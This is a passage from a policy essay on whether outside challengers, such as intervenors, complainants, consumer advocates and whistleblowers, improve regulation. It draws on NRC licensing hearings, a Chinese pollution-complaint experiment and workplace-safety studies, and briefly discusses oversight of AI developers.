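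At the hearing, the experts disagreed about how much steel was left and how fast it might corrode. The board ruled for AmerGen that December. The Commission upheld the ruling in April 2009 and the NRC renewed the licence a week later, almost three and a half years after the groups had filed their petition. A federal court of appeals rejected the groups' challenge in 2011. (The reactor closed in 2018.)

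Oyster Creek would count as a defeat for the groups in a table like Cohen's, even though AmerGen ended up inspecting a corroded safety barrier more often than it had first proposed, which was almost exactly what the original contention had asked for. The groups may not have caused this change, because the NRC's staff and its independent committee of reactor experts were also questioning AmerGen about the barrier and might have obtained the same promises without them. The outcome also doesn't show that the extra measurements prevented a failure, because the board found that the barrier had enough margin.

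An applicant can often resolve a contention of omission by supplying what is missing. The board then does not rule on the merits, so a researcher who counts only challengers' wins will miss the correction.

### The record since 2004

Since Cohen's study, the NRC has twice made litigation harder or less attractive. In 1989 it began requiring more factual support before admitting a contention. In 2004, expecting a wave of applications, it moved most hearings to a less formal procedure that relied on written evidence and compulsory document exchange instead of the broader discovery that courts allow. A federal court of appeals upheld the new procedure the same year. The NRC kept a trial-like hearing for reactor cases that depended on a witness's credibility or motives, but no board had used that provision by 2026.

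Over the following two decades, the NRC granted a hearing in 60% of the proceedings in which somebody asked for one. The rules are strict, and boards rejected most contentions, but a petitioner needs only one admissible contention to get a hearing. Many of the admitted contentions never reached the evidence stage, because the parties resolved them or the board dismissed them first.

Opponents contested nearly every application for a large new reactor and many applications to extend a reactor's life, but hardly any amendments to existing licences. The NRC granted eight combined licences, which cover both construction and operation, for large reactors, and four of these licences had gone through an evidentiary hearing. These numbers do not measure how often a hearing made a plant safer.

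The NRC also estimated the hours spent on an average proceeding in which somebody requests a hearing. Its staff spend 4,150 hours, the applicant 3,925, the petitioner 1,950, and the board and other adjudicators 4,700. The total is about 14,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for seven people. The NRC guessed the figures for applicants and petitioners based on its staff's workload.

Lawyers who represent the industry think much of this effort is wasted. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) argues that hearings remained formalistic, lengthy and costly after 2004, sometimes with long litigation over issues that had little effect on safety or the environment. Oyster Creek is a reasonable test of that claim. An industry lawyer could say the groups spent years disputing a margin that the board found sufficient, while the groups could reply that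 nobody should have had to litigate to get a corroded shell measured regularly.

### Faster contested hearings

Congress and the president have both pressed the NRC to speed up. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the agency to finish hearings within two years of accepting certain applications, mainly those for approved designs at existing reactor sites. An executive order of May 2025 set a limit of 18 months for a final decision on any new reactor and one year for a decision on keeping an existing one running. The NRC could not reliably meet those limits if a board waited for the staff to finish its review and then spent another nine months or more on evidence.

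The NRC proposed new rules in March 2026 and published the final version on 3 November. The final rules contain three tracks, as the National Law Review explains. "Standard" proceedings cover the most complex applications, including those for new reactors whose design the NRC has not approved. "Focused" proceedings cover most licence renewals and amendments, as well as reactors that use a certified design. "Expedited" proceedings cover the simplest changes, such as small increases in a reactor's power. The limits are 18 months for standard proceedings, 12 for focused and 6 for expedited, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

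Most of the time saved comes from starting the hearing earlier. It must now begin as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention, which the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said could mean within weeks. He promised that the contested hearing would never be the step that determines how long licensing takes. The final rule also sets deadlines for the board's decision and shortens appeals to the Commission. Pociask said the standard for admitting a contention has not changed.

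The NRC dropped two of its more controversial ideas. It had wanted to require organisations to use lawyers as their representatives, because non-lawyers often misunderstood the procedure and made arguments that a board could not consider. The Catawba case suggests that this is a real problem, but the requirement would have excluded groups that couldn't afford a lawyer. The NRC had also wanted both sides to submit evidence on the merits before the board decided whether to admit a contention. It acknowledged in its proposal that applicants would then spend money rebutting contentions that the board would usually reject anyway.

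As with mandatory hearings, an earlier start makes a design cheaper to change but comes before the staff have finished looking for problems. This matters to intervenors because the staff's questions to the applicant are one of the best sources of new contentions. The March proposal partly allowed for this by letting a petitioner file a new contention when materially different information appeared, and by letting the board wait if the staff wanted to take part but had not yet reached a position. The shorter schedule will also be harder for a volunteer group with one expert than for a utility with a law firm.

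After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Cohen made a broader objection to an earlier round of streamlining. She argued that licensing took so long because the regulator did not yet understand the technology, so cutting the procedure would remove scrutiny and leave the regulator just as uncertain. The objection now carries less weight for familiar types of reactor with decades of operating history. It still applies to new types, whose applications are among those the government most wants to speed up. The 18-month track gives those reactors more time than the others, but the executive order sets the same limit however unfamiliar the design is.

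The savings in legal work are modest. The NRC estimated that its March proposal would save $51.7 million over five years, or about $700,000 for each of the roughly 75 contested proceedings it expected. The saving per proceeding is less than a fifth of what the Congressional Budget Office thought one month's delay cost in 1979, before adjusting for inflation. The case for the new rules therefore depends mostly on how many reactors, if any, hearings would otherwise have delayed.

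### Hearings that nobody requests

Congress added the mandatory hearing to the Atomic Energy Act in 1957. At the time, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and members of Congress worried that it was licensing reactors out of public view. In 1962 Congress dropped the requirement for operating licences but kept it for construction permits.

For decades, a board or the Commission itself used the mandatory hearing, which members of the public could follow but not take part in, to check the staff's finished review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) ended that practice, effective 8 June 2026.

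Under the new policy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will hold the hearing about 30 days after accepting a complete application, usually near the proposed site. A staff facilitator will run it like a local council's public hearing, and residents can speak. An NRC rule issued in May, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), made this policy possible. The rule removed requirements for specific environmental findings, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026).

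The NRC gives several reasons for the change. Congress split the AEC in 1974, so the regulator no longer promotes the industry. The United States now has 94 operating power reactors and almost 70 years of regulatory experience. Anyone can read applications and safety reviews online. The Act requires only that the NRC "hold a hearing", without specifying when, or what the hearing must cover. And a second check on the staff's review takes time that the staff could spend on the review.

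These are good reasons to doubt that the old hearing was worth its cost, particularly for a standard design. But the new hearing serves a different purpose. It gives residents a chance they previously lacked to tell the staff about local conditions before the review begins, but nobody outside the staff has to examine the finished review in a hearing unless an intervenor gets a contention admitted. The Commission and the committee of reactor experts can still ask questions, especially about new designs. However, when an application had no well-organised opponent, the old hearing was the only time the staff had to defend their conclusions on the record.

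The NRC did not seek formal public comment on the policy. It reasoned that the new process was flexible enough and that the public could participate in each hearing.

### What the dockets leave out

A docket, the official file of a case, records the objections that were raised but not those an applicant prevented by fixing a problem before applying. Suppose that ten applicants each have a weak point that a hostile expert would notice. If nine fix it before applying because they expect a hearing, and an intervenor catches the tenth, the dockets will show one correction even though the hearing process led to ten. If all ten fix it beforehand, the dockets will show none, and the hearing process will look useless.

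The dockets would look the same if intervenors had nothing to contribute. Cohen noted that every construction application up to 1978 had needed design changes before the regulator would approve it. The staff required those changes whether or not anyone intervened. She also thought the staff prepared more thoroughly when they expected to face an intervenor, so some of the changes they required may have been due to the hearing.

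People who never file are missing too. Some have no standing, some can't pay an expert, and some decide they can't meet a 60-day deadline. Their objections might have been better or worse than the ones that boards heard.

A researcher could learn more by comparing the later safety records of plants whose applications were likely to face a challenge with those of similar plants whose applications weren't. Few such comparisons are possible in reactor licensing, because opponents choose which plants to fight and probably choose the ones that worry them most.

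## Experiments and statistical comparisons on outside challenge

Comparisons of nuclear plants are hard to interpret because opponents choose which ones to fight. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random which companies face a challenge. The strongest experimental evidence comes from China, where researchers in 2020 arranged thousands of complaints about factory pollution.

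### Complaints about Chinese factories

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) covers 24,620 plants that produce more than three-quarters of China's industrial emissions. Monitors at each plant send hourly emissions readings to the regulator and a public website. About a third of the plants still broke an emission limit in 2019. Local regulators were under pressure to protect growth and jobs, and before imposing a large fine they had to inspect the plant, warn it, wait a month and inspect it again. On a handful of visits with inspectors, the researchers saw that almost all the large plants already had the equipment they needed to comply. Some occasionally switched it off to save energy.

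The researchers randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups. When a plant in the "private" group (five-sevenths of the total) broke a limit, a volunteer complained to the regulator by direct message, website or hotline, or phoned the company. When a plant in the "public" group (one-seventh) broke a limit, a volunteer posted a complaint with essentially the same wording on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. The volunteers did not complain about plants in the control group (the remaining seventh).

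Graduate students who did not know which group a plant was in first checked every apparent violation. Over eight months they confirmed 5,366 of 12,596, and the volunteers filed 2,941 complaints. The table compares each group with the control group.

| Outcome | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation on a given day | 24% lower | 62% lower |
| Sulphur dioxide concentration in air emissions | about 4% lower (not significant) | 12.2% lower |
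| Chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution | under 1% lower (not significant) | 3.7% lower |

On a typical day, about nine of every 1,000 control plants broke a limit. The public complaints cut that to between three and four. The water result is less certain than the others because its estimate is slightly less than twice its standard error in most versions of the analysis.

These are averages over whole groups, and only about one plant in ten had a confirmed violation that could trigger a complaint, so the effect on plants that received a complaint was much larger. Buntaine and colleagues estimate that a public complaint cut a plant's chance of a violation on a given day by about 6 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a private complaint.

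Regulators could already see the pollution readings on their screens, so the complaints gave them no new information about the pollution. The complaints helped by making it awkward for regulators to ignore a hazard they already knew about, whereas in fire-alarm models outsiders help by supplying information about the hazard. Local officials told the researchers that protests could end their careers, and a public post is a sign that people might protest.

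To test this explanation, the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the public posts. Regulators were then about 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to document an inspection or audit of the plant. Officials in the last three years of a five-year term, when promotion is closer, also responded more strongly to public complaints. In some private complaints, chosen at random, the researchers threatened to tell higher officials or the media, but the threat made no detectable difference.

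Regulators answered about 59% of the private complaints but only 15.5% of the public posts that received no extra likes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the treatment affected which plants committed further violations. Still, the private complaints were less effective than the public posts, so judging the two channels by their reply rates would have been misleading.

The experiment also shows that ten purchased likes were enough to change where inspectors went. A company could buy likes for complaints about a competitor. The publicity did no harm here because the students had already discarded more than half of the apparent violations as false. Without that screening, it could send inspectors to plants with faulty monitors.

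### Did the pollution just move?

A regulator with a fixed number of inspectors might respond to complaints by neglecting other plants. If so, plants in the control group would pollute more, and the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of complaining.

Buntaine and colleagues tested whether complaints merely diverted inspectors by varying the share of plants that faced complaints in each prefecture, an administrative area that usually contains a city and its surroundings. In 60% of prefectures, they assigned 95% of the plants to receive complaints if they broke a limit, and in the rest they assigned 70%. If so, control plants should have done worse in the 95% areas.

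Control plants committed about as many violations in the 95% areas as in the 70% areas. Plants assigned to receive complaints committed about 20% fewer violations in the 95% areas, which suggests that widespread complaints may deter companies more generally. Air-quality stations that the factories don't control also recorded 3.5% less sulphur dioxide there. Both differences are significant only at the 10% level, but the lower sulphur dioxide readings are some reassurance that the plants were not simply tampering with their own monitors.

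The test could have missed harm to the control plants because every prefecture had complaints. If regulators had already diverted all the inspectors they could when 70% of plants were eligible for complaints, raising the share to 95% would have shown no further harm.

Each complaint took a volunteer less than five minutes, and the researchers estimate that publicly reporting every violation in China would take about 170,000 yuan of labour a year. Using the government's pollution charges, they value the resulting fall in pollution at 360 million yuan or more. The labour estimate excludes the work of finding and checking violations, and the researchers had no data on what companies spent to comply.

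### When citizens can sue

A Chinese volunteer could only ask the regulator to act. In the United States, citizen suits let people bypass the regulator, which might respond by doing less.

It is hard to tell whether private suits weaken public enforcement, because environmental groups may sue most often where the regulator is already lax. *Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010), a study of the Clean Water Act, tries to get around this problem by using features of the courts as an "instrument", meaning something that makes suits more or less likely but should not affect the regulator's behaviour in any other way. For example, a court that is friendlier to plaintiffs might attract more suits without giving the regulator any other reason to change its inspections. The method fails if the instrument does affect regulators directly, perhaps because they also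 expect to win more often in a friendly court.

Langpap and Shimshack found that citizen suits led regulators to monitor more but impose significantly fewer penalties of their own. The suits therefore partly replaced regulators' penalties.

*Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007), an earlier theoretical paper by one of the two, offers a possible reason. In its model, a regulator with limited power uses all of it when citizen suits carry a small expected penalty, and relies more on the suits as that penalty rises. This may be a sensible use of staff, since a second fine for the same discharge may add little. But if, to use invented numbers, ten citizen suits each produced a penalty and led the regulator to drop six of its own, the suits would add only four penalties overall, and the six dropped penalties might have been in places where nobody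 was willing to sue.

This only partly supports tripartism's prediction that regulators will let fewer violations pass when outsiders can prosecute, because regulators monitored more closely but left more of the punishment to others. Langpap and Shimshack studied what regulators did, so their results don't show whether the water became cleaner.

### Offices that intervene for the public

Some states pay a permanent office to represent the public in proceedings. The most common kind is the utility consumer advocate, which argues for customers when an electricity company asks a state commission to approve its prices. According to the National Council on Electricity Policy's guide *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, legislatures created these offices because individual customers could not realistically take part in such complex legal cases. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006)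 report that 31 states set one up in the 25 years after 1970.

Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, compared reviews of US electricity prices from 1980 to 2007 in states with and without a consumer advocate. In states with an advocate, commissions allowed utilities a return on shareholders' money that was 0.45 percentage points lower on average. That reduced the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. Households also paid less relative to other kinds of customer. RMI, an energy research organisation, cites a 2013 study that put the saving at $42 a year, or 3.6%, on the average household bill in the states it covered.

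Utilities also went through fewer price reviews in states with an advocate. Fremeth and colleagues think companies may have delayed asking for price increases because they expected opposition. Comparing states can reveal this kind of deterrence, which doesn't appear in nuclear dockets.

But states chose whether to create an advocate, rather than being assigned one at random. In *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, Holburn and Vanden Bergh found that a state's politics predicted this choice better than economic pressures such as rising fuel costs did. A state that elects politicians who favour consumers may also appoint commissioners who favour them, which would lower prices even if the advocate had no effect. Fremeth and colleagues adjusted for differences between states, including some they could not observe directly. This adjustment deals well with differences that stay constant,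 but less well with a political shift that brings in an advocate and new commissioners at the same time.

These results show that a funded opponent can change what a regulator decides, but they concern prices, not safety. A lower return doesn't make a power station less likely to catch fire, and could make a fire more likely if the company saved money on maintenance.

Wisconsin's Public Intervenor, the state's former environmental watchdog, had a role closer to safety. When a small town restricted aerial pesticide spraying, a landowner argued that federal pesticide law left towns no power to do so. The office defended the town's rules, and in *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991) the US Supreme Court held that federal law did not prevent local regulation. Few volunteer groups could have taken a dispute over one town's rules to the Supreme Court.

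The ruling preserved the power of towns to regulate pesticides, but it isn't evidence of how much exposure those rules prevented. The office's other work has no comparison group either, so its record is much weaker evidence than the Chinese experiment. Its abolition is more informative about how such offices survive, because an office that challenges powerful interests gets its budget from politicians those interests can lobby.

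### Paying intervenors for results

A state can instead reimburse private groups that intervene. NCEP lists this "intervenor compensation" among the ways non-profit consumer advocates pay for their work, along with state funding, donations and membership fees.

In California utility cases, the state's Public Utilities Code lets a group recover reasonable fees for its lawyers and experts if paying them itself would cause significant financial hardship and if it made a "substantial contribution" to the utilities commission's decision. A contribution qualifies if the commission adopted at least part of the group's factual, legal or policy case. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers.

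At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the 1,950 hours that an average petitioner spends on a contested nuclear case would cost $390,000. A utility with a million customers could recover that by charging each one 39 cents. A volunteer group may be unable to raise that much, so reimbursement could bring in people who would otherwise stay away.

Reimbursing the group after the decision still leaves it at risk of losing money. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of being paid in full and a 40% chance of being paid nothing, it should expect to lose $156,000 on average. It also has to cover its costs until the case is over or persuade its lawyers to wait for payment. A group as poor as the one that contested the Catawba reactor without a lawyer would probably need some payment in advance.

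Paying for contributions discourages groups from filing many issues in the hope that a few succeed, as happened with 223 issues at the McGuire plant. But it also rewards arguments the regulator is already inclined to accept. A scheme that paid only for success in the case at hand would have paid nothing for the nuclear intervenors' objections to emergency cooling systems, which were probably their most useful work.

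### What citizen voice may have cost

Bagley objects to extra procedure partly because of its expense, and the most detailed statistical evidence on expense comes from roads. In *Infrastructure Costs*, Brooks and Liscow (2023) studied the US Interstate highways, a fairly uniform set of roads that states built over several decades under federal standards. They matched annual state spending to the miles each state opened between 1958 and 1993. In inflation-adjusted dollars, a mile cost about $8.5 million in the first six years and roughly three times as much by the mid-1980s.

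The increase barely changed when Brooks and Liscow controlled for slope, water, population density and fixed differences between states, so it did not happen just because states left the miles that were hardest to build until last. Wages and the prices of materials rose far too little to explain the increase.

They suggest that part of the cause was "citizen voice", meaning the new laws, court rulings and social movements that gave people more direct influence over government from the late 1960s. For example, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required environmental reviews of major federally funded projects, and a 1971 Supreme Court decision made it easier to challenge agencies in court.

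The I-696 motorway in suburban Detroit illustrates the idea. The state built one section in the 1960s with little resistance. A later section would have split a largely Jewish neighbourhood, whose residents fought it for decades, partly through lawsuits. The state eventually sank the whole section below ground level, built three 700-foot plazas over it, added noise walls and footpaths, and hired a rabbi as a consultant. The later section cost three times as much as the first.

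To look for a wider pattern, Brooks and Liscow counted court cases per person that contained the phrase "land use", as a rough measure of citizen voice. They then estimated how much of the cost increase the growth in these cases could account for, by applying the pre-1970 relationship between cases and costs to the later rise in cases. As an invented example, suppose each extra case per 100,000 people went with $1 million more per mile before 1970. If cases then rose by two per 100,000, the method would attribute $2 million per mile of the increase to them.

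By this method, lawsuits account for 38% of the increase, although the introduction to a 2021 manuscript of the paper gives "about a quarter". Much of the lawsuits' share overlaps with that of rising household incomes and home values, which together account for 53%. Adding lawsuits raises the total to 65%, so they explain only 12 percentage points that incomes and home values do not.

Other evidence is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. After 1970, states built more elevated sections and more winding routes, and noise walls, which had been almost nonexistent, became common. Costs also rose with local income after 1970 but showed no clear relationship with it before, as expected if richer residents had gained new ways to get what they wanted. That last result fits poorly with the estimate that income explains much of the increase, because the estimate relies on the relationship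 before 1970. Brooks and Liscow acknowledge that the two methods give different answers.

They call their evidence on citizen voice "suggestive", and I think that is right. Much else changed in the United States around 1970, and the states that got more lawsuits were not chosen at random. The federal government also paid 90% of the bill, so states had little reason to refuse an expensive request. A private company that pays for its own concessions would resist harder.

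The extra money was not necessarily wasted. Planners in the 1950s could ignore the noise and division that a motorway brought to a neighbourhood, and a noise wall shifts some of that burden from residents to the road's budget. But wealthy neighbourhoods may also have obtained expensive features that few people needed. Brooks and Liscow can't tell which effect was larger. They think most of the extra money went into construction rather than legal fees or reviews, so counting only the hours lawyers spend on a challenge could miss most of its cost.

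### What carries over to AI

The Chinese volunteers had an hourly reading, a numerical limit and a regulator with the power to inspect. Highway protesters could see the planned route on a map, and consumer advocates dealt with prices that the utility had to justify to a commission. People outside a frontier developer can test its released models, but they generally can't see its unreleased models, its internal test results or what happens during training, so they can't post complaints about dangerous results they don't know about.

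Problems at AI developers may also be harder to fix. Many of the Chinese plants could comply by switching on equipment they already owned. A developer might fix some problems as easily, for instance by restoring a safeguard it had turned off to save computing power. But if nobody yet knows how to make a model behave reliably, public pressure can delay its release or restrict its use but can't supply the missing technique.

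The Chinese result applies most directly to commitments that outsiders can check, such as a promise to publish a safety report before releasing a model. Anyone can point out a missing report, and publicity may push a reluctant regulator to act. But if a published report leaves out the worst test result, outsiders will probably learn of the omission only if the developer discloses it, an inspector finds it, or someone who works for the developer speaks up.

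## Natural experiments on workers' complaints and whistleblower rewards

Researchers can't randomly choose workers to intimidate and see whether they stop reporting hazards, so they use natural experiments to learn how insiders' reports affect safety. In these, a change that workers didn't control, such as a new law or a court ruling, makes reporting riskier or more profitable for some workers than for others. The most relevant change was in immigration policy.

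### Frightened workers and serious accidents

In 2016 OSHA inspected fewer than 1% of the eight million workplaces it regulated, so it relies partly on workers to tell it where to look. Complaints led to 19% of its inspections between 2006 and 2016. California has its own inspectors, who would need more than 200 years to reach every job site in the state, according to a union federation's estimate cited by the Los Angeles Times (2025).

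*Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) examines what happens when workers become afraid to complain. It focuses on Hispanic workers, who may avoid contact with the government because they are more likely than others to be undocumented or to live with someone who is. In 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials called construction workers at an air force base in North Carolina to a mandatory safety meeting, then arrested the undocumented ones. Afterwards, complaints to OSHA dropped substantially at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers but stayed flat at those with few.

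That was one raid in one state. For their main analysis, Grittner and Johnson used a national programme, Secure Communities, which sent the fingerprints of anyone booked into a local jail to the immigration authorities. Every county had to join, but they joined at different times because scanners and staff were in short supply. Fourteen counties joined in 2008, 91 in 2009 and more than 2,000 in 2011 and 2012.

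Suppose, with invented numbers, that county A joins the programme this year and county B hasn't joined yet. In A, complaints fall from 50 to 38 at building sites, where most workers are Hispanic, and from 50 to 48 at factories, where few are, so building sites lose 10 more complaints than factories. In B, complaints fall from 50 to 47 at building sites and from 50 to 48 at factories, a difference of 1. The programme's estimated effect is 10 minus 1, or 9 fewer complaints. Subtracting the fall at A's factories removes the effect of anything that changed complaints across the whole county, such as a short-staffed OSHA office. Subtracting the difference in B removes the effect of anything that changed complaints at building sites everywhere, such as a housing slump.

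Grittner and Johnson applied this idea to agriculture, construction and manufacturing from 2003 to 2016. They measured complaints and injuries by counting the OSHA inspections that each triggered. An accident inspection follows a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers, which the employer must report by law. This is a good measure of injuries because frightened workers can't hide a death as they might a sprained wrist.

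The researchers didn't know who worked at each site, so they used the Hispanic share of each industry's workforce in each county. That share came from a 1% sample of the population and was less reliable for small workforces, so they repeated the analysis on larger ones.

| Comparison | Complaints | Serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely Hispanic workforce against one with no Hispanic workers | 18% fewer | 16% more |
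| The same, larger workforces only | 32% fewer | 30% more |
| Fifth of workforces with the highest Hispanic share against the rest | 9% fewer | 4% more (borderline) |
| The same, larger workforces only | 14% fewer | 7% more |

No industry in any county had an entirely Hispanic workforce, so the top two rows are extrapolations. In the top fifth, the Hispanic share averaged about 35%.

The percentages are also rougher than they look, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size. Grittner and Johnson's method gives accurate percentages when counts are large, but a typical industry in a typical county had only 0.4 accident inspections a year, so at least 60% of the yearly counts must have been zero.

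The accident figures are also relative. After a county joined, serious accidents fell by about 5% in the other four-fifths of workforces and stayed roughly level in the top fifth. Most of the 4% difference in the table therefore comes from the fall in the other workforces. Grittner and Johnson suggest that accidents fell there because the programme reduced employment, perhaps mostly in risky jobs.

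### Did the silence cause the accidents?

The main threat to the inference is that something else may have affected workplaces with many Hispanic workers in each county just as the county joined. Grittner and Johnson's main estimates account for trends in each industry and region, but not for everything that happened in each county in each year. When they compared industries only within the same county and year, the fall in complaints grew to 34%, which was statistically borderline. But the rise in accidents shrank from 16% to 3%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, so the test can't rule out either the original 16% or no effect.

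Another concern is that the programme started in counties near the Mexican border and the Gulf of Mexico, where there are more Hispanic workers. Without those counties, the estimated effect on accidents fell to 11% and was no longer statistically significant, although the fall in complaints was larger.

Other checks favour Grittner and Johnson's explanation. Workforces with high and low Hispanic shares had almost identical trends in accidents before their counties joined. Complaints dropped in the year of joining and accidents rose a year later, as one would expect if employers noticed the drop in complaints and let safety slip. Neither complaints nor accidents changed at workplaces with more Black workers, whom the programme should not have frightened. The Hispanic share of the workforce also held steady, so an influx of inexperienced replacements probably didn't cause the rise in accidents.

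Grittner and Johnson also looked at what inspectors found on scheduled visits, which neither a complaint nor an accident had prompted. This comes close to the test needed under Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of intimidation, because it measures danger separately from reports. Inspectors found 0.46 more violations per visit at an entirely Hispanic workplace than at one with no Hispanic workers, against an average of 1.72. But when Grittner and Johnson compared workplaces with a high share of Hispanic workers to all the rest, the difference was only 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

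The study is therefore strong evidence that fear kept workers from speaking up, but weaker evidence that their silence led to accidents. Even if it did, fewer complaints to OSHA may be only part of the reason, since a worker who fears deportation may also be less willing to argue with a foreman or refuse a dangerous task.

A later version of the study, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), reached the same conclusions. The California advocacy group Worksafe reports in *Immigration Enforcement Undermines Worker Health and Safety* (2025) that this version also found more violations of minimum-wage law. Grittner and Johnson recommend complaint channels that truly hide the worker's identity from the employer, and a formal guarantee that a complaint will not trigger an immigration investigation.

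Bijkerk and Peter, in *The effect of immigration law enforcement on workplace safety*, studied a different programme, 287(g), which lets local police enforce immigration law. They compared workplaces in participating counties with those in neighbouring counties between 2002 and 2011, and found a 4% increase in reported injuries and illnesses. Police forces chose whether to apply for 287(g), so the comparison is less reliable. Bijkerk and Peter also offer a second explanation, unrelated to complaints. If fear of deportation drives one member of a family out of work, the others may take on longer hours or more dangerous jobs to replace the lost income.

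The US Labor Department recently ended an agreement that had generally kept immigration agents away from active wage investigations since 2011, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Paul DeCamp Quoted in KQED on End of Federal Labor and Immigration*. The agreement was one of the protections that encouraged immigrants to complain. It covered wages, but workers deciding whether to report a missing guard rail may not distinguish wage inspectors from safety inspectors.

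### The cost of losing a job

Most workers who report a hazard have no reason to fear deportation, but many fear dismissal. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses large increases in unemployment benefits to measure how much that fear affects reporting. Suppose a worker earns $800 a week and expects to be out of work for 20 weeks if she is fired. She would lose $10,000 with weekly benefits of $300, but $8,000 with benefits of $400. The increase reduces what she would lose if she were fired for reporting, without changing the hazard or her employer's power to fire her.

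When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that the effect was concentrated in companies with weak internal controls and poor relations with their employees, where retaliation is more likely. This suggests that workers stay quiet partly because they fear retaliation, and not only because they think a complaint would achieve nothing.

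Regulators also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos rule out that higher benefits caused more misconduct, so the extra violations suggest that the additional complaints had substance, though they don't show that injuries fell.

Another version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No such law exists, and the estimate extrapolates from changes in benefits that covered only part of a worker's loss. Even so, an increase of only this size suggests that workers have other reasons for staying silent. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often don't know that whistleblowing programmes exist, or doubt that the regulator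 will investigate.

The estimate is also weak evidence about highly paid staff. A few hundred dollars a week would hardly matter to an engineer who stands to lose $2 million in equity, so she might respond much less to higher benefits and much more to a law that protected her shares.

In a 2022 working paper, *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval claim an effect on safety itself. The research on unemployment benefits lacks that link because it covers only complaints, violations and penalties.

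### Unions and coal mines

A union can make complaining safer by filing the complaint on a worker's behalf or defending her if the employer retaliates. Grittner and Johnson found no clear effect of Secure Communities on complaints or accidents at unionised workplaces. Among larger workforces, they estimated that accidents rose by 25% without a union and 4% with one. Worksafe concludes that unions largely shielded their members.

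That conclusion is uncertain, because much of the gap between 4% and 25% could be an artefact of the method. Only about 16% of the inspections took place at unionised workplaces, and the method tends to shrink its estimates when counts are close to zero. If accidents had become 30% more common in both groups, the estimate for unionised workplaces might still have been only a quarter of the estimate for non-unionised ones.

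Coal mining offers more direct evidence about unions and safety. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared unionised and non-unionised underground mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. The unionised mines had 13% to 30% fewer traumatic injuries and 28% to 83% fewer deaths, according to In These Times' *When Unions Save Lives*. The range for deaths is wide partly because deaths are much rarer than injuries.

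Morantz reported traumatic injuries and deaths separately because she considered them the least likely to go unrecorded. A mine manager can leave a sore back out of the records more easily than a crushed hand. According to Stanford Law School, unionised mines reported more injuries in total and more non-traumatic injuries. Morantz took this as a sign that non-union mines record fewer of their minor injuries. A researcher who counted only total injuries would have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous.

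This was not a natural experiment, because mines did not become unionised by chance. Morantz controlled for each mine's size, state, productivity and extraction method, among other things, but unionised mines may have differed in ways she couldn't measure. The unionised share of mines also fell from almost 20% in 1993 to below 10% in 2010, and the mines that kept their unions may have been better run than those that closed or lost them.

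It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from workers speaking up. Union safety committeemen look out for hazards underground, and they can raise a problem without putting an individual miner at risk of retaliation. But unions also negotiate safety rules into contracts and bring about longer and more frequent government inspections, either of which could save lives even if no miner ever complained.

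The history is hard to explain by voice alone. Morantz notes that earlier research found no evidence that unions reduced injuries or deaths in the 1970s and 1980s, although the union campaigned for safety then too. Her data and methods were better, so the earlier studies may have missed a real effect. If they didn't, something about unions or mines must have changed. She found the largest differences in bigger mines. This fits the voice explanation if managers of big mines know less about conditions at the coal face, but unions in big mines may also be stronger in other ways.

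### Suing on the government's behalf

The best-studied reward programme for whistleblowers is the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the federal government. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

Suppose a billing clerk discovers that her hospital has charged Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, $10 million for treatments it never gave. She files a lawsuit in federal court and gives her evidence to the Justice Department. The court keeps the case secret, even from the hospital, while the department investigates. The investigation is meant to take 60 days, but judges often grant extensions.

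The department then decides whether to take over the case, or "intervene". If it declines, the clerk can usually continue on her own. A company that loses must pay three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false bill, so the hospital would owe at least $30 million. The clerk would receive 15% to 25% of the total ($4.5 million to $7.5 million of $30 million) if the government took over the case, and 25% to 30% if she won without it.

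In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied federal appeals court decisions that increased whistleblowers' financial incentives to sue. Each decision binds only the courts in its own region, so whistleblowers elsewhere provide a comparison. Where incentives rose, people filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated longer and intervened in a larger percentage of cases.

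The lawsuits may also change the behaviour of companies that nobody has sued. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis examined Medicare spending after several large whistleblower cases. Spending on the kinds of care at issue fell, and he estimates that this drop saved the government several times as much as it collected in settlements. Some of the saving could have come from honest doctors who became too cautious to bill for treatment their patients needed.

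### Do rewards attract false reports?

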